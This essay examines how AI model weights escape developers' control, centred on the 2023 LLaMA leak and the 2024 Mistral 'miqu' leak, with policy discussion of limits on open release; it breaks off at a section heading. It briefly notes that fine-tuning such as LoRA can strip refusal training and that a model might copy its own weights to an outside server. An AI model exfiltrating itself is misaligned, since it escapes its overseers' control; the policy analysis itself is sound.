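# Leaked and stolen AI model weights, and what they mean for limits on open release

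## How model weights become public without a decision to release them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them. A computer that has the weights and the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers fit together) can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called "open weights". Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model's answers. Restricted access is a middle course, in which a developer lets chosen people use a model, or hold a copy of it, under certain conditions.

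Weights have sometimes become public without the developer deciding to publish them. In 2022, intruders accessed the weights of NovelAI's image generator, and copies spread. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the French company Mistral gave a model later known as "miqu" to an early customer. Both models' weights ended up on the open internet. These involuntary releases matter for policy because a developer, or a group of developers, may conclude that a model is too dangerous to publish, but withholding it protects nobody if the weights get out anyway.

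### What a copy gives its holder

Someone who obtains a model's weights pays only to run the model, not to train it, and training is the expensive part. In a 2024 study of how developers could protect their weights, the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running a finished model below half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), or less than seven dollars for a million words.

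According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights still needs the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so running them means renting servers rather than using a home computer. Developers have trouble keeping the architecture secret, because it is a small piece of information that many of their engineers must know, and an outsider may be able to work it out from the weights.

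*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, describes obtaining the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is nearly true for someone who wants to use the model, but less so for someone who wants to build the next one, because the weights don't include the training data, the code or the staff's experience.

Anyone who holds the weights can also adapt the model to a new purpose at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Much of the value of open weights comes from this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide, describes developers who adapt open models to minority languages or medical note-taking. Outside researchers can also search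 the models for flaws. But fine-tuning can be used to remove a model's safeguards.

### Why a service's safeguards do not follow the weights

A company that runs a model as a service can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse and close them, and fix a weakness for every user at once. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a person running a private copy can leave out the filters, and no one monitors how they use the model.

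Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. That training is stored in the weights, but it is fairly easy to undo. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the example of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers. An attacker can use such techniques to remove the refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. The paper also argues that a developer can test a safeguard only against the attacks it knows of, whereas someone with a copy of the model can wait for a better attack to be invented. So the leak of a truly dangerous model would be tolerable only if its safeguards also withstood every future attack, which is hard for any safeguard to do.

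Some safeguards still work after a model's weights are copied. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model has less dangerous knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. OpenAI used some of the newer protective techniques in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, and reported that versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But a developer that plans to keep its weights private has less reason to take such precautions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could pose the risks of open ones "potentially without any of the mitigations". An involuntary release may therefore be worse than a deliberate release of an equally capable model.

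### Why publication cannot be undone

A downloaded copy of the weights works as well as the original and does not depend on the server it came from. Anyone who has it can copy it again, and the copies remain even if the developer deletes the original.

Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take down a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users. It does not stop a motivated person, who needs only one surviving copy on another site or somebody's hard drive. The developer also cannot repair the copies already in circulation, since people who run their own may ignore an update, and anyone who has built the model into a product inherits its flaws. RAND concludes that once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it".

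All this applies only to public weights. A thief who copies a model and tells no one has not released it, and a foreign government that stole one for military use would have good reason to keep it to itself. That may be the worst outcome for the developer's own country, and *Certified Safe* presents it as the most worrying. A limit on open release could still keep the weights from the public after such a theft, but the thief would also be able to publish them.

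### The routes out

The simplest route is a leak, in which someone who was allowed to have the weights discloses them without permission. The developer trusts a researcher, customer or business partner with a copy on certain conditions, and the recipient passes it on. The recipient doesn't have to break through any security, so the developer is protected only by a contract and the recipient's good faith.

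Theft is copying by someone who was not allowed to have the weights, or by an insider (an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access to the developer's systems) who goes beyond what their job permits. Insider theft can be hard to distinguish from a leak. An engineer leaks weights by posting a copy they were allowed to have, and steals them by using a work account to make a copy they were not allowed to make. Copying by an outside intruder is always theft. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* also lists the possibility that a model copies its own weights to an outside server. To a developer trying to secure the weights, that would look much like theft by an insider.

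Staff can also publish weights before their employer has approved it. In April 2024 a Beijing-based Microsoft research group published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and the company removed it within hours because the team had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release. By the time Microsoft removed the weights, several people had downloaded and reposted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. One re-upload includes the original model card, Microsoft AI's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), which gives the launch date as 15 April.

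### Ten developers who keep their word

Suppose ten developers can each build a model that would give real help to someone planning a biological attack, and all ten agree to withhold it. The obvious danger is a holdout, meaning a party that could release such a model and either never joins the agreement or breaks it. Holdout risk is the chance that at least one party releases what the others withhold. A single release defeats the limit, because once one such model can be downloaded, the others' restraint no longer keeps the capability from anyone.

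Now take the obvious danger away. There is no eleventh developer, and all ten are sincere. Does the agreement hold?

If ten developers agree not to release their model weights, the weights may still become public, because other parties also hold copies. Any party that holds a full copy is a custodian. If each developer also keeps its weights with a cloud company, lends a copy to an outside evaluator and supplies one to a large customer, there are forty custodians, and thirty of them have promised nothing to the other developers. These numbers are only an illustration. Several developers might share one cloud company, which would mean fewer custodians, but a single break-in could then expose several models. Any custodian can become a releaser, meaning a party whose action, or failure to protect a copy, can put the weights in public hands. Even a developer that fully supports the agreement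 is a releaser if its security is poor.

How far this lowers the odds depends on how likely each copy is to escape and on whether the escapes have common causes. The agreement is still worth having, because developers who do not publish their weights close the one route that is certain to make them public, and because a limit can be useful even if it is temporary. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a withheld model may be exceptional only for a time, and a leak does most of its damage early, while nothing comparable is public. An agreement meant to gain a year for preparing defences has to keep the weights private for that year.

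### How often it has happened

Two counts of past incidents seem to contradict each other. In 2024, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of an irreversible leak involving a model that was among the best at the time. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

Most of the conflict between RAND's count and the finding of zero by Bengio and colleagues disappears once leaks are distinguished from thefts. RAND supports its count with press reports on Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's miqu, but doesn't specify which of them is the arguable case. Both were leaks, because the weights got out through people or companies the developer had given them to. Bengio and colleagues name "theft or leakage" as two ways closed weights can become accessible, and their finding of zero covers only theft. The two statements can both be true,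 but the zero doesn't mean that no leading model's weights have ever got out.

NovelAI does not fit so neatly. Intruders took its weights, which makes the case a theft by the definition used here, and it was publicly known. In a copyright complaint to Google dated November 2022, quoted by a Hugging Face user in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, NovelAI's owner Anlatan objected to the unlawful distribution of its "leaked checkpoint" files (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). Since even the victim called stolen weights "leaked", the wording of the sources cannot settle whether a case was a leak or a theft. RAND's count would not include NovelAI, because it covers only the most capable models of their time and NovelAI's was a specialised image generator. The *International AI Safety Report* does not mention the case. It may have been left out because the report deals with general-purpose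 AI and its passage on theft concerns closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, or because the public evidence fell short of confirmation. The report's sentence on theft contains no such restriction, but it is safer to read it as a finding about leading general-purpose models than about weights of every kind.

The finding also covers nothing after December 2025. In October 2026, intruders got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

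The zero is also limited evidence because thefts are harder to detect than leaks. When a model leaks onto the open internet, strangers can download the files and check what they are. A thief who wants to use a model quietly leaves no such public trace, and the victim may not notice the theft or may not disclose it. Bengio and colleagues themselves doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers, and they note that intruders have already been inside Microsoft's email systems. A count of publicly documented cases will therefore include nearly every leak of an important model but an unknown share of the thefts.

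## Meta's LLaMA, 2023: weights shared with approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download it. LLaMA was a family of four language models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in the accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. The largest version was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described.

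Training that largest version took about three weeks on 2,048 specialised chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Meta's researchers had trained small models on more text than usual so that they would take less computing power to run. This made a leaked copy far more useful to an ordinary person than a copy of a giant model would have been.

### Who could get a copy

Meta released LLaMA under a noncommercial research licence. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta said it was sharing the model because few outsiders had full access to large models, which slowed work on problems such as bias, toxic output and misinformation.

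Meta also had reasons not to release LLaMA more openly. In November 2022 it had opened Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, to everyone, then shut down the demo after three days of criticism over invented papers and offensive answers. When someone asked why LLaMA was more restricted, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, replied that last time "people threw vitriol at our face" (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). Five people told The New York Times (2023) that Meta's researchers had wanted to publish the model as open source and that the legal and policy teams had pushed back. Limiting access to approved researchers looks like a compromise between the two sides.

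An applicant filled in a Google form. Once Meta approved the request, it emailed a "signed" link (a web address containing a credential), which the applicant pasted into a download script, according to the instructions in the code repository, *LLaMA*. The strictness of the vetting is harder to establish. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users who said Meta gave access without much questioning. In *A Story of Rise and Fall*, a retrospective on language models, a self-described unknown with no relevant affiliation recalls getting the weights "without much trouble". People Meta turned away had less reason to post about it, so such stories may make the checks look looser than they were.

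Even with careful vetting, the number of recipients made a leak hard to prevent. The New York Times reported 4,000 recipients and more than 100,000 requests for access. If each of 4,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance that nobody did would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. If each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the chance of a leak would still be about one in three. These individual probabilities are invented, and the real leak came so early that Meta may not yet have approved all 4,000 people.

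### The torrent and the person behind it

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so it needs no central server. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), which draws on an article in The Register, gives the poster's screen name as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday evening, which would be 2 March. The post appeared in a thread where users tested how well chatbots could role-play.

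Somebody then submitted a pull request to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, proposing to add the torrent next to the link to Meta's application form, to "save bandwidth". A second pull request offered a torrent with a different set of weights. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

Press reports at the time did not name the leaker, and Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn and published the full text of an interview with The Verge, found the best clue. While downloading the torrent, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had issued to an approved applicant. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. Presser concluded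 that the leaker was probably an outside researcher, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records.

If Presser was right, this was a leak rather than a theft, because Meta had sent the weights to the person who disclosed them. It is unclear whether that person had applied honestly. Meta's spokesperson said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could describe either a false application or a recipient who broke the terms. "llamanon" may also not have been the applicant, who may have given the files to a friend.

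The link worked for Presser, so Meta had not tied it to the recipient's account or computer. Meta disabled it within two hours of Presser publicising it, but apparently not when the torrent first appeared. Until then, anyone who found the link in the torrent could download LLaMA from Meta's servers at about twenty times the torrent's speed.

### Why the takedowns did not work

Meta cut the link at around two in the morning. Presser spent 90 minutes copying all four models to a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads. Most providers charge by the gigabyte, so mass distribution would normally have cost thousands of dollars. The post announcing the download drew more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models.

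Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told reporters that the existing release strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that the company also said it would not give up its open research practices. But Meta was already asking for copies to be removed. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, shared one of the takedown notices and cautioned users against uploading the weights.

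On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository, llama-dl. According to GitHub's published copy of the notice (Meta, 2023), GitHub applied it to the repository and all of other users' copies, 403 in all. The repository offered a short script that fetched the weights from somewhere else, so removing it did not affect the Cloudflare copy, the torrent, or the files that people had already saved. Presser had pointed out that "the torrent isn't going anywhere" in the repository's notes two weeks before the notice.

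The removal from GitHub was brief. Presser's side filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material, and GitHub restored it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken the matter further. American law generally lets a host restore material after a counter-notice unless the complainant goes to court. In court, Meta would have had to argue that it owned a copyright in numbers produced by a training process, and critics were already pointing out that it had trained on other people's copyrighted work without permission. One of LLaMA's training sets was Books3, a collection of books Presser had put together.

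### From rented servers to home computers

The leaked files totaled 235 billion bytes, or about two bytes for each of the four models' combined 117 billion parameters. A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it at a reasonable speed, and few people owned a machine with enough memory for the largest LLaMA. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using it.

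Hobbyists eased this constraint within days by quantising the models, which means storing each parameter at lower precision. This loses some accuracy but greatly reduces the memory needed. The sizes in the table are the parameter counts that Touvron and colleagues reported, multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Real files are slightly larger.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits each, as leaked | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
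|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26.0 GB | 13.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 65.0 GB | 32.5 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 130.4 GB | 65.2 GB | 32.6 GB |

By 5 March a user of the forum Hacker News had reported running the 65B model at 8 bits on one rented chip with 80 GB of memory, for $1.50 an hour. Presser had expected a model of this class to need eight such chips. On 9 March cedrickchee (2023) added instructions to *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* for running a 4-bit LLaMA on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory, the kind found in gaming PCs.

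In March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs quantised models on a computer's ordinary processor, without a graphics card. An improvement in early April let the weights load almost instantly. In describing that improvement, justine (2023) attributed much of the attention llama.cpp received to how it lowered the barriers to running large models.

Not all of this activity depended on the leak. Stanford researchers, the kind of applicants Meta had invited, fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. By 19 April, less than eight weeks after Meta's announcement, Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA, a model that could interpret images and was built on Vicuna, itself a LLaMA derivative. Academic groups could probably have done much of this work with approved copies.

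The hobbyists' work is different, because the 4-bit guide sent readers to torrents of converted weights, so anyone who followed it was using a leaked copy. llama.cpp falls in between. The program contained no weights, and an approved researcher could use it legitimately, but it would hardly have attracted so many users if only 4,000 people had had the files it was written to run. The leak's main effect was to let many thousands of people tinker with a research model, and to give the tools and derivatives that others built a ready audience.

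In May 2023, about two months after the leak, SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo known by its phrase "We have no moat". In it, a Google engineer warned colleagues that open-source software like LLaMA could cost Google and OpenAI their lead. The memo was one engineer's opinion, not Google's policy, but it shows that someone inside a leading developer saw amateurs with LLaMA as a serious competitor. A New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald presented the memo alongside the views of Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president, who wanted to "think more carefully" about publishing AI code because of possible misuse.

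### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) gives the full text. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and described the model's appearance on BitTorrent as regrettable but predictable. They argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to prevent it.

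The senators asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards were meant to stop the weights from reaching the public, and whether Meta had assessed the risk that they would. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an online interface, or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers, instead of sending them the files. Either arrangement would have left researchers with no copies to leak. But some research needs the weights themselves, and the senators acknowledged in their letter that closed systems make such work harder.

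The senators' evidence of danger was weaker than their criticism of the process. They noted that LLaMA wrote a message in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. But LLaMA was a "raw" model, which Meta had not yet trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so the difference reflected the kind of product it was more than a failed safeguard. Their examples of actual use were people automating their Tinder conversations and Stanford's Alpaca, whose public demo the university had withdrawn.

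One question was whether the leak had changed Meta's plans for sharing its models. Six weeks after the letter, Meta's conduct answered it.

### From the leak to Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to the model it had tried to contain in March. Llama 2 was "free for research and commercial use", and access was no longer limited to approved researchers. Meta still kept the training data private and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

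Goldman's account gives some support to the view that the leak caused the change. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, received messages urging them to open the technology, and the leaders began weekly calls about what to do with the next release. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to keep LLaMA private to Swiss cheese. The leak had given Meta a large, free test of open release and shown that restricted release did not work.

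But Meta had been leaning towards openness for years. When LeCun discussed joining the company in 2013, he first asked whether it would publish its work, making open-sourcing a condition of sorts. The researchers behind LLaMA had sought an open release before the weights leaked, and Touvron and colleagues had trained it only on publicly available data, which they described as "compatible with open-sourcing". Zuckerberg's launch statement already committed Meta to "this open model of research", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023). Meta also had a business reason for openness, since it earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, and could undercut rivals by giving its own away.

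Demand didn't come only from the leak, since more than 100,000 people had applied to Meta for access. LeCun, the main source for the claim that the leak influenced Meta, had always favoured open release and had good reason to remember the public's enthusiasm as decisive. The leak probably strengthened one side of an existing argument and brought forward a decision that Meta might well have reached anyway. Its effect may have been greatest on the commercial terms, because the first LLaMA's licence had ruled out business use and the requests that impressed Meta's leaders were about building an industry.

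Even this weaker effect is bad for a shared limit on release. Besides making one model public, a leak can lead the developer to see that it gains from openness. A developer that had been restricting its models can then become one that refuses to join the limit.

An early leak mattered much less once Meta had settled on publishing its weights. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its new models, reportedly appeared as a torrent about a day before its planned release. The model was far stronger than the one that leaked in 2023. According to Goldman, the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best proprietary ones on several benchmarks. Meta still published the model on schedule, and the leak had little effect because it contained almost nothing beyond what Meta was about to release.

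### The dispute over harm

When LLaMA leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more broadly that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each one in wide circulation was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous ability after it was too late to recall the model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted this concern from his newsletter.

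Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had left Meta's compromise "in the worst place of all". The general public still had limited access, while any malicious person who went looking could find the files. This is a good objection to access restrictions that fail, because the people who respect them go without. But it is strong only if rule-abiding people stayed away from the torrent, and many evidently did not.

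Defenders of openness asked where the harm was. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet "there don't seem to be any documented cases". They did not count students' cheating or error-filled journalism, because the people responsible do not intend harm. LeCun argued that producing false or hateful text had never been the hard part, and that social networks could still stop it from spreading. This argument is more convincing for propaganda than for phishing, which arrives by private message. Presser recalled that people had said the same frightening things about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and that four years later nobody cared about it.

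Presser did not think this would hold for every future model. Presser answered the question of whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements with "No, but we're not there yet", and conceded that AI might become dangerous within the following ten years. So Presser and Clark disagreed less about the principle than about how close the danger was and who should decide when it had arrived, a decision Presser made in this case at two in the morning.

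Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya soon got Alpaca, a LLaMA derivative that the university had put online, to give instructions for disposing of a dead body and to produce comments supporting Hitler's views, according to the report that the NZ Herald reprinted. In a private chat, Doumbouya compared giving the public such technology to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. Stanford took the demo down. Because Doumbouya was testing the university's own demo, the episode is evidence of what a LLaMA derivative would write but not of how criminals used leaked copies.

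Later evidence has not shown the disaster that critics expected from this model. In November 2024, as Goldman notes, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. That is a serious use, but Meta had by then been publishing Llama weights for more than a year, and the report does not establish that the leak made any difference. Nearly every harm after July 2023 is similarly hard to attribute to the leak, because anyone with bad intentions could download Llama 2, a newer model, without breaking any rules. The leak can be judged on its own only for the four and a half months before that, a period for which the senators looked for examples and found Tinder and Alpaca.

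Spam and phishing messages don't show which model wrote them, so some misuse of the leaked weights probably went unrecorded. But the flood of such messages that Ladish predicted would have been hard to miss. The defenders were right about LLaMA, which could imitate Star Trek characters and write a plausible scam letter but could do little for a criminal that a patient person could not. We can infer almost nothing from this about a model that its developer withholds because it could help someone build a weapon. However, the weights of such a model could also become public within a week if its developer gave them to thousands of people on the basis of a web form.

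## Mistral's "miqu", 2024: weights given to an early customer

Paris-based Mistral AI had given the model that leaked in January 2024 only to "a few selected customers", whereas Meta had given LLaMA to thousands of researchers.

### The upload and the confirmation

On or about 28 January, a user called miqudev posted a language model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. The same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on 4chan, where LLaMA had appeared eleven months earlier.

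miqudev explained very little. The model card, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, introduced the "first model in the potential series" and gave some technical settings, but did not name a developer. People who tried the model were impressed. In most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself for publicity. This was not a silly idea, because in December the company had announced Mixtral by tweeting a link to a torrent with no explanation, as Willison noted at the time.

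Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model's origin on 31 January in a post on X, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy of "an old model". Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published in July 2023, so that it would quickly have something to offer its first customers. The main training run finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

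Nearly everything known about how the model got out comes from that post. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or say what the customer's contract allowed. If the employee was permitted to handle the files, this was a leak rather than a theft.

### How users inferred the origin

The name was the first clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

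The second was the prompt format. Developers train a chat model with particular markers around the user's message, and miqudev's card gave Mistral's as the ones to use. This was weak evidence, since anyone can train a model on another company's format. The card also mentioned sequences of 32,000 tokens, the same length as in the file name of Mistral's Mixtral torrent.

Users relied more on the answers, which resembled those of Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral offered only through its own service. Such a resemblance can reveal that one model was trained from another, because a model keeps some of its quirks through later training. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes an experiment with odd tokens that made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave erratically. Each base model's pattern of erratic behaviour carried over to the versions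 trained from it, so the experimenter could match several of them to their base models. But two models can also give similar answers because they were trained on similar data, or because one was trained on the other's output.

Comparing the weights can distinguish these cases. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Its test did not flag them as related. Nobody outside Mistral could have run such a test on Mistral Medium in January 2024, because it requires the weights of both models being compared.

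Users correctly identified the model as Mistral's, but many thought it was Mistral Medium, apparently wrongly. Mensch described an older model and did not mention Medium. Two models from one small company could easily produce similar text.

Miqu caused excitement because of the scores reported at the time, which are now only of historical interest. Second State, a software company, relayed a tester's results that placed miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and at about 61% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. TechBriefly relayed a score of 83.5 for the 4-bit version on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, where only GPT-4 did better. A copy that users had converted to another format got 75.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. On a harder set of tests that Hugging Face introduced later, the same copy solved about 11% of the most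 difficult mathematics problems.

### Quantisation, with numbers

Hobbyists had to quantise LLaMA themselves, but miqu was already quantised when it leaked. Its 70 billion weights would take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a quantising program has to round the weights. It divides them into small blocks and spreads the 16 levels across the range of each block. If the weights in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and the program rounds a weight of 0.234 to 0.2. The program stores only the number of the nearest level for each weight, along with the scale needed to turn each block's numbers back into weights.

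The scales take up space, and the program usually keeps the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Real files are therefore larger than the simple multiplication suggests. miqudev posted three versions, whose sizes appear in the file list of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*:

| Version | 70 billion weights at that precision | Actual file | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 17.5 GB | 25.5 GB | 2.9 |
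| 4-bit | 35.0 GB | 41.4 GB | 4.7 |
| 5-bit | 43.8 GB | 48.8 GB | 5.6 |

The 4-bit version could just fit on two high-end gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each, while the original 16-bit weights would have needed six. The employee may have leaked the quantised files only because the customer had no others, but they were also the most convenient form for hobbyists.

### Converted and merged copies

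Most tools for fine-tuning and merging models expected 16-bit weights, so users converted the files back to that format. The best-known conversion is 152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf*, made from the 5-bit file. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a listing by a company that runs models for paying users, dates the conversion to 30 January, the day before Mensch's confirmation.

Converting back cannot undo the rounding. In the example above, the program turns the stored level back into 0.2 and writes it with more digits, but the file has no record of the original 0.234. The converted model is almost three times the size of the 5-bit file but contains no more information. Labonne called it "a good unquantized version", but only its format is unquantized. Further training might improve the model, but it would produce new weights rather than recover Mistral's.

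152334H checked the conversion by prompting both versions for "eloquent high camp prose about a cute catgirl". The answers were identical for most of the first sentence and then diverged, so the conversion was close to the leaked file. Only someone with the original weights could measure how much the quantisation had degraded the model.

Whatever the loss, people soon released fine-tuned versions of the leaked model. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates one version to 31 January, three days after the upload. Another, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, reportedly scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, slightly above the leaked model's score.

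Other users merged models, which means combining the weights of existing models without a full new training run. A simple method is to stack layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80 of miqu's 80 layers, making a 120-layer model in which layers 21 to 60 appear twice. On the model's card, its maker credits Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use the company's newer official models instead. *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates slices of miqu with slices of a different model.

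152334H tried to stop others from merging the model by attaching a "NOMERGE" licence to the conversion. Hugging Face's page for the conversion later listed 50 merges and 25 fine-tuned models. One popular descendant was built for uncensored role-play. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) describes it as a merge "based on a leaked Mistral model". Featherless, a commercial service, offered this model even though it was made partly from weights that Mistral had never published.

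### What a watermark can trace

Mensch mentioned the watermark in brackets and did not explain how it worked. A watermark in a model is a hidden feature that its developer can later recognise. One method is to train the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase. A developer with ten customers can give each customer's copy a different phrase. If a copy turns up in public, the developer tries all ten phrases, and the one that works identifies the customer.

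Marks of this kind need not make the model noticeably worse. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) added one to Mistral 7B, and the model's MMLU score without worked examples fell from 59.69% to 59.59%. Marks can also survive some of the changes hobbyists make to a model. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) tested marked Mistral models after merging them with another model in four ways. The marks mostly remained detectable, though the results were 10 to 20% worse than for models based on Llama 2.

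A developer that didn't watermark its model can still test whether someone else's model was trained independently, if it kept a record of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that use the order in which the developer's own model saw its training texts. These tests require either a great deal of output from the suspect model or training several more models for comparison.

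All of these methods work only after the weights have got out. A watermark does not stop anyone from copying a file or running it. It may deter a customer who knows about it, but not an employee who has never heard of it. If every customer receives the same mark, it proves only that the model is Mistral's. A unique mark can identify the customer, but finding the person responsible depends on the customer's own records of who copied what. Mensch knew that the leaker worked for a customer, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark or from the customer's confession. The LLaMA leaker seems to have made that leak traceable by accident, by leaving a personal download link in the torrent.

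### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch's only public request to the uploader, miqudev, was for credit, and Mistral did not publicly ask for the files to come down. Mensch proposed a change titled "Might consider attribution" to miqudev's model card on Hugging Face, and miqudev accepted it. VentureBeat described this as a comment, but it was an edit, and it increased the card from 491 bytes to 8.53 kB. A later copy of the card, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above an enormous logo drawn in block characters, which is almost certainly what Mensch added.

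One Hugging Face user wanted the model removed and argued in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving it up would set "a dangerous precedent" and discourage companies from contributing to the site. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent, and one quoted the advice to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder". On 4 February, miqudev's account was still joking with visitors in *desu*, a thread that desuAnon had opened. A later file list for miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows that the files were still there about a year after the upload.

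Mensch's response was shrewd because it got Mistral's logo onto a model that was widely discussed that week. Meta had sent takedown notices for LLaMA, which brought bad publicity and didn't get the weights back. But Mistral could be relaxed about this model, so its response is a poor guide for a developer whose leaked model is dangerous.

### The customer as custodian

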